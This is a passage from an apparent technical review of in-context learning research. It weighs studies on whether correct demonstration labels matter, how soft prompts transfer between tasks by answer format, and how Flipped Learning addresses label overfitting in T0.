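The patterns were more extreme in MetaICL than in the other models. The mapping from inputs to labels had little influence with either direct or channel scoring. The input text also had little influence with direct scoring, as did the label space with channel scoring. Min and colleagues suppose that meta-training leads a model to use only the simpler features of demonstrations, because the format is easier to pick up than the mapping. If this held for meta-training in general, it would strongly support the claim that the gains come from learning the format.

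MetaICL provides only limited support for that conclusion. It is a single model with 774 million parameters, and it was trained on demonstrations, whereas T0 and FLAN were trained on written instructions. The tests of the separate components compared it with GPT-J, which is almost eight times as large, so the effects of training and size can't be separated. GPT-2 Large would be the natural control, but it often performed at chance with direct scoring. The size of the main effect is also uncertain, because an appendix gives a loss of 1.9 points for MetaICL with channel scoring on classification, twice the upper end of the range in the main text.

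Min and colleagues expect their findings to carry over to models that follow instructions, and cite Webson and Pavlick in support. T0++, however, did reliably better with good instructions than with bad ones when it had no examples, so the parallel is at best partial. (Other researchers have put wrong examples into instruction tuning itself, which tests the idea more directly.)

### When correct labels matter

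The first detailed reply came within months. Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, found that GPT-J lost as much as 80 points on a hate speech dataset when every demonstration had the wrong label. They argued that averages over many datasets had hidden such cases, and measured the effect of labels on each dataset separately. Let s be the percentage of demonstrations with correct labels and y the accuracy. They fitted the line

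y = β₀ + β₁s

and called the slope β₁ the sensitivity. Over 17 classification datasets the sensitivity was 0.309, so accuracy fell by about 0.3 points for each percentage point of labels that became wrong. Along such a line, going from all correct to all wrong costs 31 points, and going to random labels in a two-way task costs about 15. On single datasets the slope ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815.

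A second measure compares the loss from random labels with the whole benefit of demonstrations:

(accuracy with correct labels − accuracy with random labels) / (accuracy with correct labels − accuracy with no demonstrations).

A value of 0 means random labels give the full benefit, and 1 means they give none. This measure helps when two tasks differ in how much a model gains from demonstrations, because the slope alone does not reflect that difference.

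Much of the disagreement with Min and colleagues comes from differences in set-up. In Yoo and colleagues' comparison, random labels had a small effect with channel scoring, five datasets and a score that gives rare classes equal weight, but a large effect with direct scoring, all 17 datasets and plain accuracy. Channel scoring lowered sensitivity to the labels in both models tested. They also found that sensitivity was low mainly on datasets where the model barely beat guessing, which supports the suspicion that labels made little difference in some of the original results just because the model was failing at the task.

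Yoo and colleagues' largest numbers need to be corrected for label imbalance. In a dataset where most items share one label, reversing the labels also changes which label is most common in the demonstrations, and a model may just repeat that label. When they gave the demonstrations equal numbers of each label in several unbalanced datasets, sensitivity fell to 0.308 for GPT-J and 0.189 for the larger GPT-NeoX. So the mapping from inputs to labels has a real effect, even if it doesn't explain all of the 80 points.

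Yoo and colleagues also found that prompts describing the task in more detail made the models less sensitive to wrong labels without reducing accuracy. The description may have supplied information that the model otherwise had to take from the labels, but they did not test whether an equally long but irrelevant text would have the same effect.

### Recognising a task and learning one

A model could get a good score from demonstrations in two ways. It could recognise a task that it already knows, or it could learn a new rule from the pairs. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, gave the distinction a precise form. A model that only recognises the task makes the same prediction from the inputs and the labels as two separate collections as it does from the pairs:

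P(y | x, {(xᵢ, yᵢ)}) = P(y | x, {xᵢ}, {yᵢ}).

Random labels keep the two collections and destroy the pairing. Arbitrary labels, such as numbers, keep the pairing and remove the familiar answer words. A third manipulation reverses the labels, so that "negative" follows every positive text. The two ways of using demonstrations predict different scores in a two-way task:

| Labels in the demonstrations | Score if the model only recognises the task | Score if the model only learns the mapping |
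|---|---|---|
| Correct | High | High |
| Random | High | About chance |
| Reversed, marked by the original labels | High | Near zero |
| Arbitrary, marked by the new labels | About chance | High |

Pan and colleagues tested correct, random and arbitrary labels on 16 datasets with three families of base models, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. They randomly reassigned the numbers used as arbitrary labels for each test item, because even "0" is associated with "negative", and removed all wording about the task. With random labels, accuracy stayed roughly flat as models grew or received more demonstrations, and the smallest GPT-3 model was about 10 points above chance with eight demonstrations. With arbitrary labels, extra demonstrations helped small models little but improved large models steeply. The largest GPT-3 model and OPT-66B, an open base model, needed 16 demonstrations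 to match their accuracy with correct, natural labels.

This explains much of the earlier conflict, since Min and colleagues worked mostly with models of up to 13 billion parameters, which recognise tasks much better than they learn them. It also calls for caution about NLI, where accuracy with arbitrary labels rose more slowly than in sentiment analysis. Pan and colleagues concede that a large model might handle arbitrary labels by matching them to concepts from its earlier training, which would be an advanced kind of recognition.

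Reversed labels are a harder test, because the model has to act against the usual meaning of the words. Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, gave models 16 demonstrations per class and reversed a growing share of the labels. When all the labels were reversed, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3 percent to 22.5 percent. It would have fallen to 9.7 percent if the model had followed the new rule perfectly. The GPT-3 models fell only to about chance, including the largest, which had learned arbitrary numbers well in the tests by Pan and colleagues. That model evidently stopped relying on the labels' usual meanings but did not learn the reversed ones.

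Jerry Wei and colleagues also compared Google's PaLM models with their instruction-tuned versions, Flan-PaLM. This comparison tests meta-training better than MetaICL does, because the two versions of each model are the same size. With the arbitrary labels "foo" and "bar", the smallest Flan-PaLM beat its base model by 9.6 points and nearly matched a base model eight times as large. With reversed labels, PaLM's accuracy went as low as 31 percent, while no Flan-PaLM model went clearly below chance. Instruction tuning had made the models better at learning a new mapping but also more reliant on the ordinary meaning of answer words.

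The first of these effects contradicts the idea that meta-training leaves a model with only the simpler features of demonstrations. The second resembles what Li and colleagues found in GPT-4, which often wrote the usual class name when told to swap the names. Neither effect has to come with every kind of instruction tuning. The model that reversed its answers so well, text-davinci-002, belongs to OpenAI's InstructGPT family, whose models also had training in following instructions. Flan-PaLM's training used natural answer words throughout, which may be why it held on to them. (Symbol tuning, a later method, replaces these words with arbitrary symbols during training.)

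Resistance to reversed labels is not always a fault, as with the swapped "yes" and "no" in Webson and Pavlick's tests. A person who saw 32 reviews with the wrong labels might well assume the labels were a mistake.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

The finding about the label space has held up best. In *In-Context Fixation*, Liu (2026) confirmed that random labels reduce accuracy only a little. Liu then gave six base models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters eight demonstrations that all had the same label. In one task, the model had to say whether a description fitted a dog or a cat. When all eight demonstrations were labelled "cat", accuracy on descriptions of dogs was at most 12 percent. Qwen3-8B scored 86 percent with balanced labels, 42 percent with seven "cat" labels out of eight, and 0 percent with eight.

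These figures look worse than they are, because Liu counted only the items whose answer was missing from the demonstrations, and a reader who had seen "cat" eight times might also conclude that the answer is always "cat". A second experiment avoided this problem by using five different nonsense words as labels in the demonstrations. Four models gave these words between 42 and 67 percent of the probability and gave "dog" less than 0.2 percent. The labels thus restricted the output even when they were varied and meaningless. Rank classification between "dog" and "cat" would not have shown this restriction.

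Identical labels still produced gaps of 52 to 87 points in instruction-tuned models when Liu used the plain prompt. In one of these models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the gap shrank to 18 points when the prompt was formatted as a chat. Other model families reacted differently to the chat format.

Recognition and learning also seem to depend on different parts of a model. In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) studied attention heads, the components that carry information from one place in a text to another. They ranked the heads by how strongly their output favoured the permitted labels as a group, and separately by how strongly it favoured the correct label over the other labels. Disabling the top 3 percent of heads in the first ranking cut the share of answers that were permitted labels from nearly 100 percent to about 20 percent.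 Disabling the top 3 percent in the second ranking lowered accuracy by about 30 percent, but lowered the share of permitted answers by only about 10 percent.

Yang and colleagues then added the output of the first kind of head to prompts without demonstrations, and accuracy rose to about the level that demonstrations give. Poor zero-shot results in these tests therefore came largely from failing to identify the allowed answers. Yang and colleagues define recognition more narrowly than Pan and colleagues, as finding the label space, while Pan and colleagues also include the use of prior knowledge about the task. The two abilities may be less separate during training, since Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) found in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* that they compete while a base model learns.

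The claim that correct labels hardly matter has less support. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on eight tasks. With eight demonstrations, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 79.3 percent with correct labels and 52.8 percent with reversed ones. Reversing the labels lowered its score from 92.5 to 47.4 percent on a set of film reviews and from 77.6 to 58.9 percent on MNLI, a three-class NLI dataset.

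Krishna Kumar reports an override rate of exactly zero and concludes that models of this size cannot override the meaning of labels. But the rate would be zero for any model, because it counts only answers that match both the true label and its reversed version, which no answer can do. The accuracies show a more mixed result. On the film reviews, slightly more than half of the answers followed the reversed labels in the demonstrations, although every prompt also contained an instruction to classify the sentiment in the ordinary way. Neither the demonstrations nor the instruction clearly determined the answers.

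Other results also suggest that there is no sharp threshold in model size. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that even models with little more than a billion parameters gain from demonstrations with reversed options. A model can improve this way without reversing most of its answers, because it starts with the ordinary labels and so scores badly by the reversed ones. Kossen and colleagues (2023) found in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* that LLaMa and Falcon models usually did significantly worse with reversed labels than with ordinary ones, even with the largest number of demonstrations tested. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) describes a model that learned reversed sentiment labels, but needed many more demonstrations to do so than to take on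 a persona.

Changing the model's parameters helps more than adding text to the prompt. In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025), prompting alone did very poorly on reversed yes/no answers, while training on the task did much better, especially when combined with demonstrations. In *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, de Wynter (2025) accepts that using demonstrations meets a mathematical definition of learning, but finds that it generalizes poorly to unfamiliar tasks and relies on regularities in the prompt.

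Liu, Krishna Kumar, and Yang and colleagues tested models with up to 34 billion parameters. Their results therefore do not contradict the finding that much larger models can follow reversed labels, nor do they show how the strongest models of 2026 would respond.

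## Soft prompts trained with matching and non-matching answer formats

Testing the middle claim, that format matters more than the meaning of the task, requires an experiment that varies both. Ye, Jang and colleagues (2022) came close to running one in *Retrieval of Soft Prompt Enhances Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, another version of the paper that the phrase "answer choice format" comes from. They trained a soft prompt for T0 on one task, used it on another, and compared how much it helped when the two tasks had similar content and when they had similar answer formats.

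A soft prompt is a short series of vectors (lists of numbers) placed before the input, in positions where the model would normally receive word vectors. Training changes only these vectors, not the model itself. Researchers can therefore train a soft prompt on film reviews, place it before natural language inference (NLI) items, and measure how accuracy changes.

### How RoSPr selects a soft prompt

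Ye and colleagues called their method RoSPr, for "retrieval of soft prompt". They used the T0 model with 3 billion parameters and 230 of the templates from its meta-training, which cover 29 datasets. For each template they trained a separate soft prompt of 100 vectors on 5,000 items sampled from the dataset. If h is the template, x an input and y its correct answer, training looks for the vectors E that maximise

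P(h(y) | E, h(x))

while all of T0's own parameters stay fixed. One soft prompt contains about 204,000 numbers, or 0.007 percent of the size of the model.

Ye and colleagues then chose one of the 230 soft prompts for each new task. For each soft prompt, they stored 100 of its training inputs, written out in their template, and used a small language model to convert each input into a single vector. For a new task such as RTE, they took 32 items without their answers, converted them in the same way, and found the ten closest stored inputs for each. Each of the 320 matches counted as a vote for the soft prompt it belonged to. They put the soft prompt with the most votes in front of every RTE item and kept the ordinary written instruction after it.

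With the RTE template that asks "Can we infer that", for instance, the vote chose a soft prompt trained to judge whether two Quora questions mean the same thing. This prompt raised accuracy from 59.57 to 73.29 percent. The stored inputs used in the search include the template's text, so its results can depend on layout and listed answers as well as subject matter.

### The gain over T0 alone

RoSPr improved T0 on ten of eleven held-out datasets. The table shows the mean score and the scores on five of the datasets, in percent. In COPA, the model picks the more likely cause or effect of an event. In WiC, it decides whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, and in WSC, whether a pronoun refers to a given person or thing.

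| Dataset | T0 | T0 with RoSPr | T0 with the best soft prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 64.55 | 71.54 | 73.79 |
| CB | 45.36 | 49.48 | 58.10 |
| COPA | 75.88 | 78.75 | 81.13 |
| WiC | 50.69 | 51.76 | 55.26 |
| WSC | 65.10 | 64.52 | 68.17 |
| Mean of all 11 | 51.22 | 53.24 | 55.60 |

RTE alone accounts for almost a third of the rise in the mean. The last column is an upper limit, because it uses the correct answers to pick the best soft prompt for each template. Some of its advantage is luck, since the best of many candidates on a small test set usually looks better than it is.

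A variant of the method corrects for T0's bias toward particular answers. It gives T0 the template with no item filled in and measures the probability of each permitted answer. Without an item, the answers should be equally probable, so the variant divides each soft prompt's number of votes by the standard deviation of these probabilities. The mean rose only to 53.40.

On 14 harder tasks from BIG-bench, another collection of tests, RoSPr raised the mean score from 42.56 to 44.95 percent. The whole gain came from two tasks, on concepts and on Hindu knowledge, which rose by 22 and 18 points. The mean over the other twelve fell by about half a point.

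In WSC, the one dataset where RoSPr did worse, more than 60 percent of the correct answers in the test data are "No". A program that always answers "No" scores 63.46 percent, which is more than the 61.45 percent of the T0 with 11 billion parameters. The smaller T0 beats this program by less than two items out of 104. Both models could have got their scores just from knowing that the answer is "Yes" or "No" and leaning towards "No", so scoring above 50 percent doesn't show that they can resolve pronouns.

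### Same data, different answers

To isolate the effect of answer format, Ye and colleagues compared soft prompts trained on the same dataset with different templates. For RTE, COPA and WiC, they took the source dataset that had most often supplied the best soft prompt and picked one template with the same answer format as the new task and one with a different format.

The soft prompt with the matching format did better on all three datasets, and the one that RoSPr chose automatically did about as well as the matching one. Ye and colleagues published the results as bar charts, and the scale for WiC runs only from 50 to 54 percent, so the difference there is at most a few points on a task that T0 can hardly do. The scale for RTE runs from 60 to 72 percent, so the difference there could be larger.

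The comparison supports the weak claim that answer format makes a difference when other things are roughly equal. Ye and colleagues infer from it that the way a task presents its answers matters more than the content of the training data, but it cannot show that because the content was the same on both sides. They had also chosen the source data for its good results, so they varied the format only after settling on the most helpful content.

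### Matching answers from an unrelated task

A second comparison varied the content too. RTE and WiC both have yes/no answers, and Ye and colleagues tried soft prompts from three source tasks on them, each in a yes/no version and in a version with other answers:

- Paraphrase, for example whether "He died in 1951 and retired in 1956" restates another sentence.
- Sentiment, for example whether a reviewer enjoyed a film.
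- Multiple-choice questions.

The yes/no version did better in all six cases. Among the yes/no versions, the one trained on sentiment did best on both datasets, ahead of the one trained on paraphrase, although judging a film review seems to have little in common with comparing two sentences. If these results hold, the sentiment soft prompt with matching answers therefore also beat the paraphrase soft prompt with other answers. The middle claim predicts this pattern, which is the most direct evidence for it so far.

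Other results in the same paper point the other way. For each template of the held-out tasks, Ye and colleagues recorded which type of source task had supplied the best soft prompt. The table gives the shares in percent:

| New task | Paraphrase | Multiple-choice questions | Sentiment | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLI | 61 | 16 | 9 | 14 |
| Completing a text | 0 | 94 | 0 | 6 |
| Pronoun reference | 31 | 25 | 6 | 37 |
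| Word senses | 80 | 0 | 20 | 0 |

Paraphrase helped most with the two tasks that compare sentences, and multiple-choice questions helped most with choosing the end of a text. Task type and answer format overlap here, since paraphrase templates often have yes-or-no answers. But sentiment templates can have them too, and they ranked first far less often.

In the appendix, the best soft prompt for each of the ten RTE templates was trained on PAWS, a paraphrase dataset. Sentiment must therefore have come out ahead on RTE because Ye and colleagues compared it with a weaker paraphrase soft prompt. The choice of soft prompt matters a lot, even within one dataset. With the template "Are we justified in saying that", one soft prompt trained on PAWS scored 58.12 percent and another scored 71.12, compared with 61.01 for T0 alone.

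The 13-point gap between two soft prompts trained on the same data confirms that the template matters, but the answer format may not be the reason. The weaker prompt was trained with a template named "paraphrase-task", which, judging by its name, may ask the model to write a paraphrase. That would be a different task, not just a different way of answering. Templates for one dataset also vary in wording and layout, so this comparison changes both the instruction and the answer words.

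The best soft prompts did not always have matching answers either. For four RTE templates that ask for a yes or a no, the best or joint best soft prompt was "PAWS-ANLI GPT3", which, judging by its name, copies the GPT-3 template that uses "True" and "False". On CB, the best soft prompt for five of the 15 templates came from a dataset of dialogue summaries. For three of those five, it came from a template for writing a dialogue to fit a summary, a task that has no answer choices to match and little to do with inference. But CB has only 56 items, so with this many candidates an unexpected best prompt may be due to chance.

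It is hard to tell how large the random variation is. For the template "Does this imply", the appendix lists the same soft prompt twice, at 68.59 percent as RoSPr's choice and at 71.48 percent as the best available. If both entries refer to the same vectors, measurements can differ by almost three points for no stated reason, which would be enough to reverse a close result between two source tasks on WiC.

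Even if soft prompts trained on sentiment reliably outperformed those trained on paraphrase, there would be two possible explanations. Ye and colleagues take the difference to show that similar content is of little use. But paraphrase may do worse because it is too similar. A soft prompt trained on it could carry over the rule that both sentences must mean the same thing, which would fit the harm to RTE from paraphrase training that Sanh and colleagues had mentioned. In that case, the model would be sensitive to what the task means, and a neutral task with matching answer choices would do less damage than a similar task with a different rule.

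One row of the appendix is clearer evidence that format matters than the comparison of source tasks is. When a CB template offered the answers "guaranteed", "possible" and "impossible", T0 scored 8.93 percent, far below the third expected from guessing, and no soft prompt changed the score. That is 5 correct answers out of 56, which suggests that T0 gave the same answer every time. With the template "Does it follow that", T0 scored 64.29 percent on the same items.

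### More templates or more datasets

Ye and colleagues also varied how many soft prompts RoSPr could choose from, either by keeping all the datasets and raising the number of templates from 60 to 230, or by keeping all the templates and raising the number of datasets from 8 to 30. They tested on RTE, COPA, WiC and Winogrande (a set of pronoun problems). Adding templates helped more than adding datasets at a similar number of soft prompts, and the benefit of more datasets levelled off.

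They see this as further support because new templates bring new answer formats, while datasets of one type tend to share theirs. However, the additional datasets all belonged to the same eight task types, so the series does not show what a new type would have added. New templates also bring new wordings and sometimes new tasks. The result is useful to anyone building such a collection, but it is weak evidence about which property of the templates produced the effect.

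### Task location

Ye and colleagues explain their findings through "task location", an idea from Reynolds and McDonell. A language model acquires many abilities while learning to predict text, and on this view a prompt leads the model to one of those abilities rather than teaching it a task. Ye and colleagues cite Min and colleagues for the view that demonstrations work the same way. They conclude that the answer format is a better guide to the right ability than the content of a similar task, and that a meta-trained model "takes less effort" to understand its input than the wording of the prompt would require.

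The idea fits RoSPr well because T0 had already learned from all the source tasks during meta-training, so 100 extra vectors trained on the same data can hardly have taught it much that was new. When a soft prompt raises accuracy on RTE by seven points, T0 must already have been able to compare the sentences, and the prompt made it use that ability more often or give the answer in the right words.

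The experiment is also limited as evidence for the strong claim, which is about where the benefit of meta-training came from. The soft prompts measure what helps a model that has already been meta-trained, and a format cue might be the most useful addition because T0 had already learned the content. Later experiments that varied the instruction-tuning tasks themselves found that closeness of content matters. Ye and colleagues also ran the matching experiment on only one small model, which they name as a limitation. They did not try the method on the larger T0, which was more sensitive to its instructions in Webson and Pavlick's tests.

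### Transfer between tasks in other models

A year earlier, Su, Wang and colleagues (2021) had reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *On Transferability of Prompt Tuning for Natural Language Processing*. They trained soft prompts on 17 tasks of six types for RoBERTa and T5, two families of models without instruction tuning, and reused each soft prompt unchanged on the other tasks. The reused prompts worked well on tasks of the same type, sometimes better than a soft prompt trained on the new task itself, but on tasks of a different type they mostly worked no better than random vectors.

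Differences in answer words could have explained the poor transfer between task types. The NLI tasks used "yes" and "no", the sentiment tasks "positive" and "negative", and the paraphrase tasks "true" and "false". Su and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment on a small RoBERTa model, using the same numbers (1, 2 and so on) as the answers to every task. Transfer between different types generally did not improve. They concluded that the types require distinct abilities, which a shared set of answers cannot replace.

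A difference in the prompts may explain why the two studies conflict. Su and colleagues put the soft prompt directly in front of the input, with no written instruction, so only the soft prompt could specify the task. A soft prompt trained on reviews then leaves the model judging sentiment when it should be judging inference. RoSPr keeps the written instruction for the new task. A soft prompt from the wrong task can help there because it only has to make T0 tend to answer "yes" or "no", and something else in the prompt has to make T0 compare the sentences. That could be the instruction, or just the presence of two sentences and a question, as Webson and Pavlick's misleading templates suggest.

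The numbers are also a weaker match than shared words. "Yes" means much the same after a question about a film as after one about an inference, but the number 1 means "positive" in one task and "entailed" in another only because the experimenters assigned it those meanings, so each soft prompt has to learn them from its own data. The result by Su and colleagues is therefore good evidence that sharing a label space is not enough for transfer, but it does not test answer words that keep the same meaning across tasks.

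*ZeroPrompt* offers a different kind of check. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *ZeroPrompt*, trained Chinese language models on up to about 800 tasks, with a soft prompt for each task, a list of the possible answers and a description of the task in every prompt. A new task has no soft prompt of its own, so they tried several substitutes. The table shows the average score on unseen tasks:

| Soft prompt for the unseen task | Score |
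|---|---|
| None | 31.98 |
| Average over training tasks, weighted by similarity | 40.65 |
| Taken from the most similar training task | 40.95 |
| Random vectors | 41.57 |

A program trained to recognise which task a text came from judged how similar the tasks were. Borrowing the soft prompt from the most similar task gave no improvement over random vectors. Xu and colleagues suggest that tasks with similar inputs can still require different answers, which makes it hard to find the right soft prompt to borrow.

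The loss of more than nine points without any soft prompt has a simpler explanation. These models were always trained with a soft prompt at the start of the input, so removing it made the input unlike those in training. The effect comes from layout alone, since the vectors that repair the damage are meaningless. T0 was not trained this way, and random vectors might well harm it, but Ye and colleagues did not report that test. Without it, we cannot tell how much of RoSPr's gain depends on choosing a suitable soft prompt.

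Xu and colleagues also measured the effect of removing the list of possible answers. Scores fell by 5.65 points on unseen tasks, from 41.57 to 35.92, and by 2.95 points on tasks of a kind the model had trained on. The answer format therefore mattered more on tasks that were less familiar to the model. Both results are compatible with content mattering too, because every version in this comparison kept the task description.

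### Answer format inside the model

If format and content affect a model separately, they should be separable in its internal states. Su and colleagues took a step toward testing this by recording which of a model's neurons each soft prompt activates. In the largest T5, the activated neurons overlapped by 62.0 percent on their measure for two soft prompts for the same task, and by 46.1 percent for soft prompts for different tasks. This overlap predicted transfer between tasks better than the similarity of the soft prompts' vectors did, although the correlation was only 0.37 in that model and 0.50 in the large RoBERTa.

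However, the overlap could come from either content or format. Su and colleagues recorded neuron activity as the model produced its answer, and in their main experiment tasks of the same type mostly had the same answer words. Two soft prompts could activate the same neurons because both prepare the model to write "positive" or "negative".

Research on task vectors has a similar problem. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) defines a task vector as an internal state that encodes the current task, which researchers extract while the model reads demonstrations. The vector counts as successfully formed if a model that receives it performs about as well as it does with the demonstrations, and better than it does with no help. But Yang and colleagues found that models without demonstrations often fail because they do not give a permitted answer. A vector that conveyed only the permitted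 answers could therefore produce much of the required improvement if the model already knows how to do the task.

According to *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025), how such vectors encode a task "remains poorly understood". *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) reports that the usual task-vector methods fail on an artificial language whose long-range structure has no compact summary. The clearest sign of a separation is still that Yang and colleagues got different effects from disabling two kinds of attention heads.

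A more direct test would extract a task vector from NLI demonstrations answered with "yes" and "no", then add it to a prompt whose answer choices are "agree" and "disagree". If the model classified the sentence pairs more accurately while using the new words, the vector would have to contain information about inference that does not depend on the answer words. If the model answered "yes" or "no" instead, much of what looks like a representation of the task would be a representation of its answer format.

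## Answer words that a model never met in training

A model that can judge whether one sentence follows from another should be able to answer in new words, such as "agree" and "disagree". *Guess the Instruction! Flipped Learning Makes Language Models Stronger Zero-Shot Learners* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested whether T0 could do this. The researchers, who include four of the five behind RoSPr, found that when the answer words varied, T0 did far worse than a model they had trained in a different way.

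### Twenty pairs of answer words

Ye and colleagues used a thesaurus to compile 20 pairs of answer words for the same two classes, including "yes" and "no", "true" and "false", "agree" and "disagree", "yep" and "nope", and "willing" and "unwilling". For CB, which has three classes, they added a third word to each pair, such as "maybe" or "perhaps". They tested the models zero-shot on three datasets whose tasks were new to the models and on two from the training data, IMDB (film reviews) and PAWS (paraphrases).

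Their new model, called FLIPPED, had 3 billion parameters in this test. The table shows its lead in average F1 score over T0 and over a control model that Ye and colleagues trained in the standard way on the same 20 datasets:

| Dataset | Used in training | Lead over T0, 11 billion | Lead over control, 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | No | 19.72 | 16.42 |
| CB | No | 12.32 | 13.46 |
| WSC | No | 10.81 | 7.82 |
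| IMDB | Yes | 26.63 | 20.74 |
| PAWS | Yes | 31.91 | 34.66 |

(The paper is inconsistent about the third dataset, which is WSC in the results but WiC in the description of the set-up.)

With the usual templates and familiar answer words, T0 scored 80.91 on RTE and the small FLIPPED model scored 71.03. If the two tests are comparable, the new answer words turned T0's lead of about ten points into a deficit of almost twenty.

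The F1 score makes such deficits look larger than accuracy would. A model's F1 score for a class combines the share of its predictions of that class that are right with the share of the class's items that it finds. Ye and colleagues average these scores over the classes. A model that gives the same answer to every item in a balanced two-way task has an accuracy of 50 percent but an average F1 score of 33. Some of T0's deficit may therefore come from repeating one of two unfamiliar words rather than from misjudging the sentences.

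Some of the pairs would also puzzle a person. "Willing" is a strange answer to whether one sentence follows from another, "refused" is a poor opposite of "without doubt", and one of the replacements for "maybe" is "nn". An average over all 20 pairs doesn't separate T0's poor performance on reasonable synonyms from its poor performance on bad ones. But FLIPPED was tested on the same words, so their oddness alone can't explain the gap between the two models.

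### Label overfitting

A model overfits when it learns features of its training data that do not carry over to new data. Ye and colleagues call this label overfitting when those features are the answer words. During meta-training, T0 repeatedly produced a limited set of answers. When it chooses between two words outside that set, its ranking may depend more on the words themselves than on the input.

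The results on IMDB and PAWS are the best evidence for this. T0 had trained on both datasets, so unfamiliarity with the tasks can hardly explain its failures, yet its deficits there were larger than on the unseen tasks. Its ability to classify film reviews evidently depended on the answer words used in training.

Ye and colleagues conclude that the original tests overstated how well T0 generalises. Sanh and colleagues had held out whole types of task, but most of their held-out classification tasks still used "yes" or "no", answers T0 had seen in training. A truly new task may also have new answers. T0's score on RTE is still useful, but only as evidence about tasks that offer "yes" or "no".

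CB and ANLI, a harder collection of NLI items, provide another check because they have a third answer, such as "maybe". T0 and the control model mostly answered "yes" or "no" on both datasets, whereas FLIPPED used all three answers. But on ANLI, both sizes of FLIPPED scored only between 32 and 35, about what random guessing yields when three answers are equally common.

Ye and colleagues tried to correct label overfitting in the smaller T0 by measuring its preference for certain words, using the probabilities it gave each answer when the input was empty, and subtracting that preference. The correction lowered the model's average score from 36.79 to 33.59 on classification and from 55.53 to 46.40 on multiple-choice questions. Label overfitting is therefore not just a constant preference for certain words, which the correction should have removed.

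*Did You Read the Instructions?* (2023) independently supports this. Removing the list of permitted answers from the instruction hurt performance most on tasks whose answer words were absent from training. It had no effect on tasks with familiar answer words, because the model had already learned which words to expect.

### From predicting the answer to predicting the instruction

The remedy, Flipped Learning, changes what the model has to predict. Let I be the instruction, x the input and l one of the permitted labels in the set L. T0 chooses the label with the highest

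P(l | I, x).

Bayes' rule rewrites this probability as

P(l | I, x) = P(I | x, l) P(l | x) / P(I | x).

As in channel scoring, the denominator is the same for every label. Ye and colleagues then assume that all labels are equally likely given the input alone, which makes P(l | x) equal to 1/|L|, where |L| is the number of labels. This is the uniform-prior assumption. It leaves only one term that differs between labels, and FLIPPED chooses the label with the highest

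P(I | x, l).

FLIPPED takes the input and a proposed answer and estimates how well the instruction fits them, so it never has to produce the answer word.

Suppose the answers for the two Iraq headlines are "agree" and "disagree", with "disagree" correct, and a model gives these invented probabilities:

| Quantity | agree | disagree |
|---|---|---|
| P(l given x), before the instruction | 0.80 | 0.20 |
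| P(I given x and l) | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Product of the two | 0.008 | 0.006 |

The standard method in effect compares the products and picks "agree", because the model's strong bias toward that word outweighs its poor fit. Flipped Learning compares only the middle row and picks "disagree".

The uniform-prior assumption is often false. A glowing film review makes "positive" more likely than "negative" before anyone asks a question, and the method discards that information. But the prior also contains the model's bias toward familiar words, so ignoring it can improve the choice of answer even when the assumption is false.

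Channel scoring also treats the label as given, but it predicts the input along with the instruction. *Noisy Channel Language Model Prompting for Few-Shot Text Classification* (2021) showed that a channel model could choose a label that was missing from training, which models trained to predict labels never did. But when Ye and colleagues meta-trained a model with channel scoring, it did worse than the control on most unseen tasks. They suspect that producing a whole question from only an answer is too unnatural.

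The model should predict only the instruction, but many T0 templates mix the instruction with the input. Ye and colleagues therefore replace the instruction with blanks, which the model has to fill in. In their example, the model receives "The girl was found in Drummondville", a blank, "Drummondville contains the girl", another blank and the answer "Yes".

### The unlikelihood loss

Training on correct answers alone did not work, because the model learned to produce the instruction whether or not the answer fitted the input. It could predict the instruction from just the kind of input and the kind of answer. For example, two headlines followed by "yes" suggest an inference question just as strongly as two headlines followed by "no".

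The ordinary training loss, which training tries to make small, is

L_LM = −Σ log P(I_t | x, l_c, I_<t),

where l_c is the correct label, I_t is token number t of the instruction and I_<t stands for the tokens before it. Ye and colleagues added an unlikelihood loss for a randomly chosen wrong label l_w:

L_UL = −Σ log(1 − P(I_t | x, l_w, I_<t)).

The L_UL term grows as the model assigns a higher probability to the instruction given a wrong answer. The total loss is L_LM + λL_UL, with λ = 3.

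For example, if an instruction is a single token and the model gives it a probability of 0.9 after both the correct and the wrong answer, L_LM is already low, at about 0.11, but L_UL is 2.30 and the total loss is 7.01. Lowering the probability after the wrong answer to 0.1 leaves L_LM unchanged and cuts the total to 0.42. Only L_UL rewards the model for comparing the answer with the input.

Without the added term, FLIPPED did much worse on 14 common language tasks. But when Ye and colleagues added the term to the control model, its performance got worse on classification and improved only slightly on multiple-choice questions.

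### Where Flipped Learning wins and loses

On 14 BIG-bench tasks, FLIPPED with 11 billion parameters averaged 55.17 percent, and T0 of the same size averaged 46.79 percent. GPT-3 reached 45.48 percent with three demonstrations, and PaLM with 540 billion parameters reached 60.80 percent with one.

Four of the tasks account for more than four fifths of the gain over T0, and some of them have very few examples. On a task about invented concepts, the scores of 46.88 and 15.63 percent correspond to 15 and 5 correct answers out of 32. T0 did better on three of the fourteen tasks, including one about film dialogue.

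The comparison with T0 also mixes the effect of the new method with the effects of other changes in training. Ye and colleagues used about half of T0's datasets and about 5 percent of its training compute, and their control model still beat the T0 of its size. On questions about Hindu mythology, the control scored 50.29 percent, slightly more than the small FLIPPED and far more than the much larger T0, which scored 29.71 percent. Flipping the prediction cannot explain the control's advantage over T0. A fairer estimate of the benefit of flipping is the 4.82 points by which the small FLIPPED beat the control on BIG-bench, although the two models started from slightly different versions of T5. Ye and colleagues trained no control with 11 billion parameters.

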